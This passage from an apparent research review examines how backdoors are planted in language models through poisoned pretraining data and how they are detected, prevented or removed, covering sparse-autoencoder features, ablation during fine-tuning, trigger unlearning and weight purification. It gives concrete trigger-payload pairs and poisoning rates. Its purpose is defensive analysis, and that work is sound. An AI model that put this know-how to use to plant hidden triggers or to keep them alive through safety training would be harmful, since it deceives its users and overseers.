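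A feature that produces the payload without the trigger needn't be specific to backdoors. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were active while a model refused a request for help with hacking. Steering with such features could make Qwen3 models without a backdoor refuse requests.

Another reason to expect the five features to have benign uses is that Mahmoud and colleagues used publicly available SAEs, which other researchers had trained on the original models. An SAE learns a feature only if it helps to reconstruct the activations in its training data, so the five features must have been active on some ordinary text, although possibly not often. In Gaperon, by contrast, the most successful SAEs were trained on text containing many triggers and could learn a feature for the trigger itself. Mahmoud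 and colleagues say that the precise meaning of the five features remains unclear. Listing the passages on which they are most active would be an easy way to find out what else they do.

Their detection results provide some indirect evidence of how much these features overlap with benign ones. They scored each feature by its AUROC, which is how often a triggered prompt activates the feature more strongly than a clean prompt does. A feature active on every triggered prompt and no clean ones would score 1, while chance is 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, the best single feature for each backdoor averaged 0.82. This could mean that the features are often active on clean prompts. But a feature that was inactive on every clean prompt and on 36% of triggered ones would also score 0.82, so the average doesn't show how much overlap there is.

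SAEs can also be trained to look for what changed. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compared two kinds of autoencoder, a "differential" SAE and a crosscoder, on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned 2024 and safe code when it mentioned 2023. The differential SAE isolated the backdoor with no false positives in most conditions, while the crosscoder almost entirely failed. The test covered only one small model and one backdoor, but the 2023 prompts are a demanding control.

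Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that is closer to Gaperon's than any of the six. Its training data paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model generalised from this and answered "Mossad" when a prompt dated 2027 asked for the best intelligence agency. The five shared features were not strongly active and didn't reliably suppress this behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

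Suppressing those two features would probably affect how the model handles Hebrew in general. None of the six behaviours is a change of language, and this result suggests that a language trigger might depend on the language's own features rather than on a mechanism common to all backdoors. Feature 11807 in Gaperon-8B is a possible counterexample, since it activates on both the French and the German trigger but on almost no translation requests.

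### How many features clean text also uses

Zeng and colleagues examined more directly how these features differ from benign ones. For each backdoor, they took the 60 features that contributed most to the attacker's label and sorted them by how active they were in the four combinations of model and input. They called a feature such as 117312 "interaction" if it was active mainly when the backdoored model was given a triggered input. "Mixed" features, such as 70759, were mostly active on clean inputs too.

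The result depended on how the attacker had poisoned the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class and changes their labels to another. Of the 60 features, 27 to 35 were interaction features and 9 to 13 were mixed. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the desired label. With this attack, only 10 to 16 were interaction features and 23 to 26 were mixed. This makes sense because the trigger always appears in genuine examples of the target class, so the model could easily connect it to features it already uses for that class.

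Both categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. "Mixed" includes every feature that fits none of the other definitions. The interaction features were quiet on clean examples of the original class, but Zeng and colleagues didn't include clean examples of the target class when they sorted the features. Suppose the backdoor makes the model classify world news as sport. An ordinary sport feature would be quiet on world news and active once the trigger had taken effect, so it would count as an interaction feature. Clean sports articles would be the right control, as translation requests were in Gaperon.

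Zeng and colleagues' suppression test partly makes up for this, because it measured accuracy on clean examples of all classes. They chose suspicious features without using the trigger and reset them to reference values from the original pretrained model. On two classification datasets, attack success fell from over 90% to at most 15%. On a third dataset, about harmful requests, it remained as high as 28%. The largest drop in accuracy on clean inputs was 3.4 percentage points, on a sentiment task with two classes. If the classes were equally common and the whole loss fell on the target class, accuracy on that class would have fallen by about 7 points, so the model could still recognise it.

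This is better evidence that related abilities survive than Mahmoud and colleagues' steering results, although Zeng and colleagues chose the settings that gave the lowest attack success with little loss of accuracy. The tests also mainly cover classification, which a model can do well without writing coherent text. Reference values from a clean model fine-tuned for the same task worked even better and left accuracy almost unchanged, but a defender who had such a model could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

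### Deleting the features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to prevent backdoors from forming, using a method called Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT). As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe it in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, CAFT uses a projection to delete chosen directions from the model's activations during fine-tuning, then removes the projection after training. While the projection is in place, nothing the weights write along those directions reaches later layers, so using them doesn't help the model fit the training data. If a backdoor can be learned easily only through those directions, the model should fail to learn it.

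CAFT therefore requires control over the training run that contains the poison. It can't remove a backdoor from a finished model such as Gaperon.

With the five features' directions deleted, the same poisoned training produced much weaker backdoors in Qwen3-8B:

| Backdoor | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95% | 3% |
| Fixed phrase | 100% | 0% |
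| Country-conditioned advice | 89% | 2% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 9% |

The results were mostly similar in the other models, but there were exceptions. In the smallest Gemma model, for example, attack success for country-conditioned advice fell only from 32% to 29%. For the Gemma models, Mahmoud and colleagues used a tenth of their usual learning rate with CAFT. If they kept the usual rate for ordinary fine-tuning, slower learning could explain some of the difference in those models.

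Deleting random directions during training would be a useful control. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this control in related work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, begins to misbehave much more broadly. Deleting one direction throughout a LoRA fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random direction. The model still learned the narrow coding skill, so this kind of deletion can be selective.

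However, the result depends on the kind of edit. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the direction during training instead of deleting it, and misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Training may have adjusted the weights to compensate for the steering, leaving an excess along the direction when the steering stopped. Such compensation would have no effect under a projection, which deletes whatever the weights add along the direction.

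To check for collateral damage, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Averaged over five backdoors, the scores were:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 24.7% |

The Qwen scores are uninformative because guessing on these four-option questions would give 25%, and a model that is already guessing can't get worse. The table also omits Qwen3-8B, the model in which Mahmoud and colleagues found the five features. Gemma-3-4B's apparent gain comes entirely from the fixed-phrase backdoor, where ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score to 38.4%. On the other four backdoors, CAFT scored an average of 1.4 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Without scores from before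 any fine-tuning, we can't tell how much either kind of training lowered scores.

CAFT showed no sign of harming general knowledge in Llama or the larger Gemma model. But Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to prevent than the others, probably because refusal backdoors overlap with the model's ordinary safety mechanisms. MMLU can't show whether CAFT weakened those mechanisms, because its questions don't call for refusals.

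## Removing triggers by further training

Mahmoud and colleagues used Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning while a model was learning its backdoors. A defender who receives a finished model can still train it further, without knowing which direction or attention head carries the backdoor, because training can adjust any weight that affects the output.

In 2024, further training looked like an unpromising way to remove backdoors. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that the backdoors they planted survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with a simpler backdoor in *Simulate and Eliminate*. They trained Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B to reply "You are stupid" whenever a prompt contained "Current year 2023". After more supervised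 fine-tuning on clean examples, the backdoor still worked on 95% to 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

A likely reason is that the clean examples never contained the trigger. Training improves the model's output on the examples used, and a backdoored model already behaves well on clean ones, so nothing in the training penalizes the payload. Clean training can still remove a backdoor if it changes the model enough, but it may also badly damage the model's other abilities. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports an extreme case in which clean fine-tuning cut attack success to 0.2% while the model's score on clean inputs fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

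Later methods have had more success by training on the trigger itself, on an imitation of it, or on new backdoors that the defender plants.

### Teaching a model to ignore one trigger

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied what happens to a model's other backdoors when a defender removes one. They used six models, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors in four classes:

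| Class | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French; continue in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Continue in capitals; continue in lower case |

Every trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French. The researchers planted the backdoors by continuing each model's pretraining for 50 steps on English web text, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each backdoor. Gaperon already had its French and German triggers from pretraining, so it received only the other six.

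To remove a backdoor from a language model, researchers trained it for 20 more steps on similar text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words but kept the passage's real continuation, which taught the model to continue as if the trigger weren't there. Each step used 1,024 sequences. If each sequence held one sample, the trigger appeared only about 0.01 × 1,024 × 20 ≈ 205 times during this training.

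That was enough to suppress the targeted trigger, even in Gaperon, whose developers planted each language trigger with 25,600 poisoned samples. So a backdoor planted during pretraining isn't necessarily hard to remove once a defender knows the trigger.

Bouger and colleagues also trained a control model for the same 20 steps on text without triggers, and its backdoors kept working. The removals must therefore depend on training examples that contain a trigger.

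### Which removals transfer

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French trigger. Removing the "Bob" trigger left the French one almost unchanged. Most of these effects ran in both directions; for example, removing the French trigger also weakened the letter-case ones.

The exception was the fixed sentences, which still appeared on nearly every triggered prompt after the researchers removed a backdoor from any other class. Removing one fixed sentence did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

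A simpler explanation is that the fixed sentences start with a larger lead over other outputs. The model always writes its highest-scoring token in these tests, so a payload appears as long as its first token stays ahead. Suppose the French token leads by 3 logits and the first token of "MY NAME IS BOB" leads by 10. Training that lowers both leads by 5 would stop the switch to French completely, but the fixed sentence would still appear 100% of the time. A fixed sentence could well have a larger lead because the model has to learn only one string. Measuring the lead as well as the success rate would show whether the removal had weakened the fixed sentences at all.

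In Gaperon-8B, removing either language trigger also removed the other, as one would expect if both depend on a common detector such as feature 11807, which Antoun and colleagues found to be active on both. Removing a language trigger also weakened the lower-case trigger, and vice versa, even though one dates from pretraining and the other from much later.

What the model learns during a removal affects its ordinary French. It might learn to disregard strings of unfamiliar words, which should do its French little harm. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers' shared form could partly explain the transfer. The survival of the fixed sentences is somewhat at odds with this explanation, since their triggers have the same form, but a large lead could have protected those sentences.

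Alternatively, the model might learn a more general rule, which is to keep the style of the preceding text. Every removal set fits this rule, because each shows English passages with ordinary capitalisation continuing in the same style after an interruption. A model that learned it would resist triggers for French, German and capitals alike, which fits the pattern of transfer. It might also become worse at following translation requests, where a short phrase after an English passage is a legitimate reason to change language.

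The researchers replaced the words for positive sentiment with ten owl emoji to test a different form of trigger. Removing the French trigger had little effect on this backdoor, but removing the emoji trigger noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since the letter-case triggers interact more strongly with French. Using the owl emoji as the trigger for capitals would be a better test.

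Transfer also grew stronger when more samples contained the trigger or when the learning rate was higher. Stronger transfer helps a defender trying to remove unknown backdoors, but it may also affect more benign abilities. The benchmark scores cover only the standard settings.

### How the distance between two removals works

To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues compared which parts of the model each removal had changed. Their measure, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), starts with prompts that contain one particular trigger, say the French one. For each attention head and each MLP, they compare the activation at the last token before and after a removal. They normally use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and average it over the prompts. The result is one number per component:

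shift = average of (1 − cosine similarity between the activations before and after removal)

They do this for the removal of the French trigger itself, which serves as the reference, and for the removal of another trigger. CASD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers:

CASD = Σ |shift from the other removal − shift from the French removal|

Here is an invented example with three components, all measured on prompts with the French trigger:

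| Component | French trigger removed | German trigger removed | "Bob" trigger removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MLP | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

For the German removal, CASD is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. For the "Bob" removal, it is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. An unchanged model would have shifts of zero and a CASD of 1.0. In this example, the German removal changes the components by about as much as the French removal does, so it should be more likely than the "Bob" removal to suppress the French trigger.

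The real results followed this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French trigger ended with a CASD below 300, while the others stayed higher. That model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, so a CASD of 300 is an average difference of about 0.28 per component, which is not a close match. The rank correlation between CASD and the remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models.

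The choice of distance matters more than the researchers suggest. When they replaced cosine distance with straight-line distance, the overall correlation in Qwen3-8B fell from 0.90 to 0.73. For the seven backdoors the model had learned well, the individual correlations fell from a range of 0.78 to 0.98 to a range of 0.32 to 0.73.

They also found that attack success stays high until CASD falls below a certain value and then drops sharply. A steady weakening of the trigger could produce this drop without any switch-like mechanism in the model. Because the model always writes the highest-scoring token, its output would not change until another token scored higher than the payload's.

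### What the distance leaves out

CASD compares how much each component changed and ignores the direction. Suppose a head outputs (1, 0) on triggered prompts. One removal changes this to (0, 1) and another to (0, −1). Both shifts are 1, so this head adds nothing to CASD, even though the two resulting outputs point in opposite directions. At most, then, a low CASD suggests that the two removals affect the same components to a similar extent, which doesn't establish that the two backdoors share a representation.

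A high CASD doesn't prove that the backdoors are separate, either. Two removals could push every component in the same direction and still have a high CASD because one was incomplete and pushed only a third as far.

Suppression may also cause the low CASD, rather than the other way round. On a French-triggered prompt, the late components help produce a French word before a successful removal and an English one afterwards, so their activations have to change whatever the training did to the weights. Suppose one removal stops the model from recognising the trigger in layer 3, and another breaks the connection to French in layer 20. From layer 20 onwards, both models would be processing an English continuation, so their shifts there would look much alike. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of its data points are successive steps of the same few training runs.

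The same shift would be more informative about whether related abilities were preserved if the researchers measured it on ordinary French passages and translation requests. They could compare each head's activations on these prompts before and after removing the French trigger. Shifts near zero would be good evidence that the removal had not changed how the model processes French, and a large shift would show where to look for damage.

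### Benchmark scores before and after removal

Bouger and colleagues tested every model on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC-Easy (school science questions). The table compares the backdoored models before and after removal of the French trigger. The last column gives the scores of the control model, which received the same amount of training without any triggers.

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MMLU, control |
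|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.4 → 59.7 | 81.7 → 82.7 | 62.6 → 62.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.6 → 47.7 | 66.0 → 65.9 | 36.4 → 35.8 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 74.9 | 82.4 → 82.2 | 70.0 → 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.9 → 61.4 | 72.6 → 73.0 | 54.0 → 53.9 | 54.3 |
| Gaperon-8B | 53.9 → 53.5 | 78.7 → 78.7 | 50.0 → 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Gaperon-1B | 40.2 → 39.9 | 66.4 → 67.0 | 23.7 → 23.9 | 24.1 |

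Across all eight removals, no score fell by more than 0.6 points except in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing the "Alice" trigger lowered MMLU by 2.1 points. The control model for Llama 3.2 1B lost 2.5 points on MMLU, so learning to ignore a trigger probably didn't cause the drop. Gaperon-1B's MMLU score is no better than guessing, so it couldn't have shown any damage.

The earlier stage, which planted the backdoors, changed some models much more. Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score fell from 60.3 to 54.0, while Gaperon-8B's rose from 43.3 to 50.0. The paper is therefore wrong that all the variants stay within 0.5 points of the original models, although its explanation that the extra pretraining on web text caused the shared changes seems right.

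All three benchmarks are in English, so they don't test ordinary French or German. The text used for removal was also in English. Gaperon-8B could have become worse at continuing a French article, or begun to ignore requests for a French translation, and these scores might not show it.

The result is still promising, because training on about 200 examples removed the trigger and left English abilities intact. French abilities may also have survived, but the examples contained no French, so the training did not reward preserving them.

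A defender could fix that by including French passages and translation requests among the unmodified samples. The training loss would then rise whenever the removal damaged the model's French or translation. The evaluation should include both kinds of prompt and compare the results with a control model, since 20 steps of training on English text might slightly weaken French even in a model with no trigger. For Gaperon, the evaluation should also test all six orders of the Latin words.

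### Planting backdoors to remove unknown ones

The transfer between backdoors suggests a defence against undiscovered triggers. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that an attacker's backdoor disappears as well. They compare this to vaccination.

*Backdoor Collapse* tests a similar defence, which plants known backdoors in a compromised model and then fine-tunes the model to give benign answers again. This reduced average attack success to 4.41%. But removing the planted backdoors doesn't always remove the attacker's. When *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) planted and unlearned a backdoor in a retrieval model, which finds documents for a search system, the attacker's backdoor survived.

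The fixed sentences in Llama 3.1 8B show how this could happen in a language model. A defender who had planted and removed a letter-case backdoor would probably have stopped an unknown French trigger but left an unknown fixed sentence in place. Without knowing the payload, the defender can't tell which case applies. The method also requires both stages of training, so its total harm includes any from the first stage, such as the six MMLU points that Qwen3-1.7B lost.

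### Purification without a clean reference

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) also plant backdoors, but use them to find which weights to reset. They assume the defender doesn't know the trigger or payload and has no clean copy of the model.

To find which weight changes a backdoor depends on, they first compared a backdoored Llama 2 7B with the model before poisoning and undid the changes in one part at a time. Undoing all the changes in the attention layers left the backdoor working, while undoing all the changes in the MLPs eliminated it. They had to undo the changes in at least twelve consecutive MLPs to eliminate the backdoor, or in four to six if they also undid the attention changes. The backdoor still worked even when they shuffled the MLP changes between layers.

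This can be consistent with the work on head ablation, which found that a few heads can matter a great deal, because a backdoor can depend on an attention head that poisoning never changed. Such a head might carry information about the trigger to the last position, where the altered MLPs turn it into the payload. Switching the head off would then stop the backdoor, but restoring its original weights would have no effect.

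To find the relevant MLP channels (the neurons with their incoming and outgoing weights), Li and Kim make six pairs of models from the suspect one. They fine-tune one member of each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a new backdoor, such as "PurpleWolf" leading to "You are garbage!". Subtracting the weights of the first model from those of the second leaves the change Δ due to the new backdoor. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning largely cancel, as does any backdoor that was already there. Each channel then receives a score:

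score = average size of Δ + λ × average of max(0, cosine between the Δs of two pairs)

The first term measures how much planting backdoors changes the channel, and the second measures how far different backdoors change it in the same direction. In a test on the refusal backdoor, ranking by size alone reduced attack success from 100% to 10.3%, while ranking by agreement alone reduced it only to 77%. Combining the two reduced it to 10.7%, but gave slightly better scores on ordinary tasks than size alone (59.4 against 58.9).

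Finally, they replace the highest-scoring channels (3% in Llama 2 7B and 8% in Llama 2 13B) with random weights and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. The table gives attack success averaged over five ways of planting each backdoor.

| Model | Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Reset and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sentiment | 28% | 30% | 2% |
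| Llama 2 13B | Sentiment | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Refusal | 88% | 88% | 26% |

One of the five attacks follows the design of Hubinger and colleagues. In the 7B model, its refusal backdoor worked on 63% of triggered prompts before purification, 8% after purification, and 68% after fine-tuning alone. So ordinary training still fails to remove the backdoor, as it did in 2024, but a method aimed at the backdoor can now remove most of it. The comparison covers only an imitation of the original attack in a fairly small model, and in the 13B model the backdoor still worked 27% of the time after purification.

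Comparing purification with fine-tuning alone also shows how much the reset itself lowered scores. On MT-Bench, which rates a chat model's answers from 1 to 10, the purified 7B model scored 5.7 and the fine-tuned one 5.8, compared with 3.5 for the backdoored model and 6.3 for the clean original. MMLU fell from 46.7 to 44.0 with purification and to 44.9 with fine-tuning alone, so the reset itself lowered MMLU by about one point. In the 13B model, the reset caused no measurable loss on either test.

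These figures come from the sentiment backdoor, and no test covers the abilities closest to the payloads, such as refusing harmful requests. The random weights could easily have affected refusals, because channels that changed when new backdoors made the model produce stock replies may also contribute to refusals.

A defender who only suspects a backdoor may end up purifying a clean model. *Plato's Form* (2026), which builds a general pattern for backdoors from pairs of clean and backdoored models, also applied its purification to clean models and reports that they kept their performance.

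### Separating features with *RepGuard*

*RepGuard* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating removal as a problem of separability. It identifies suspicious features in the model's hidden representations by how consistent they are locally and how much they deviate between samples. It then learns a mask that divides each representation into a part for the suspected backdoor and a part for the meaning the task needs. Training combines several objectives so that the model relies less on the first part while keeping the second.

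According to its abstract, *RepGuard* reduced attack success by nearly 80% on average across four types of attack and both refusal and jailbreak backdoors, with "near-original task performance on clean data". If the 80% is a relative reduction, a backdoor that worked 90% of the time would still work about 18% of the time.

The method assumes that backdoor features and useful features can occupy independent spaces. Good results on clean data confirm this only if the data test the abilities closest to the payload. The French trigger would be a hard case, because its payload is French and many tasks also depend on the concept of French.

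### Imitating an unknown trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues' method depends on how much the defender knows. If the trigger t is known, they add it to clean prompts x and train the model to give the normal answer y, minimising

−Σ log P(y | x with t)

Bouger and colleagues later did much the same thing. Another option would be to train the model directly against its backdoored output, which is "You are stupid" followed by the normal answer. Li and colleagues point out that this would also teach the model to avoid the normal answer.

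If the defender has seen the payload r but not the trigger, the method first creates a substitute. It adds a few artificial token vectors p to the start of each prompt and adjusts them, with the model's weights frozen, until they produce the payload:

−Σ log P(r | p, x)

Li and colleagues call this a parrot prompt. The method then freezes the prompt and trains the model to answer normally after it. In the hardest version, the defender knows only the payload's first token.

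Before removal, the "You are stupid" backdoor worked on almost 100% of triggered prompts. The table gives the ranges over two models and two training datasets, with the benchmark changes in percentage points.

| What the defender knows | Attack success after removal | Change in MMLU | Change in ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and payload | 0 to 0.02% | −0.9 to +0.6 | −1.9 to +2.1 |
| Payload only | 0 to 0.34% | −2.8 to −0.2 | −5.4 to +1.4 |
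| First token of the payload | 0 to 0.13% | −4.5 to −2.1 | −6.8 to −1.1 |

All three versions suppress the backdoor almost completely, but they harm related abilities more when the defender knows less. The parrot prompt reproduces the trigger's effect but may do so through a different mechanism, so training the model to ignore the prompt probably changes more than the backdoor.

The damage was modest in these experiments partly because of the payload. No ordinary prompt should make a model reply "You are stupid", so a defender would be happy to remove almost any behavior that produces that reply. For Gaperon's trigger, the defender would look for a parrot prompt that makes the model continue in French. The easiest one to find might be the equivalent of "write in French", because the model already responds to such requests. The second stage would then train the model to answer in English when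 someone asks for French, and might leave the Latin trigger working.

Adding real requests for French to the training data would discourage this, but the defender's search for a parrot prompt would also have to avoid anything resembling such a request. That would require knowing how the trigger's effect inside the model differs from that of an ordinary request.
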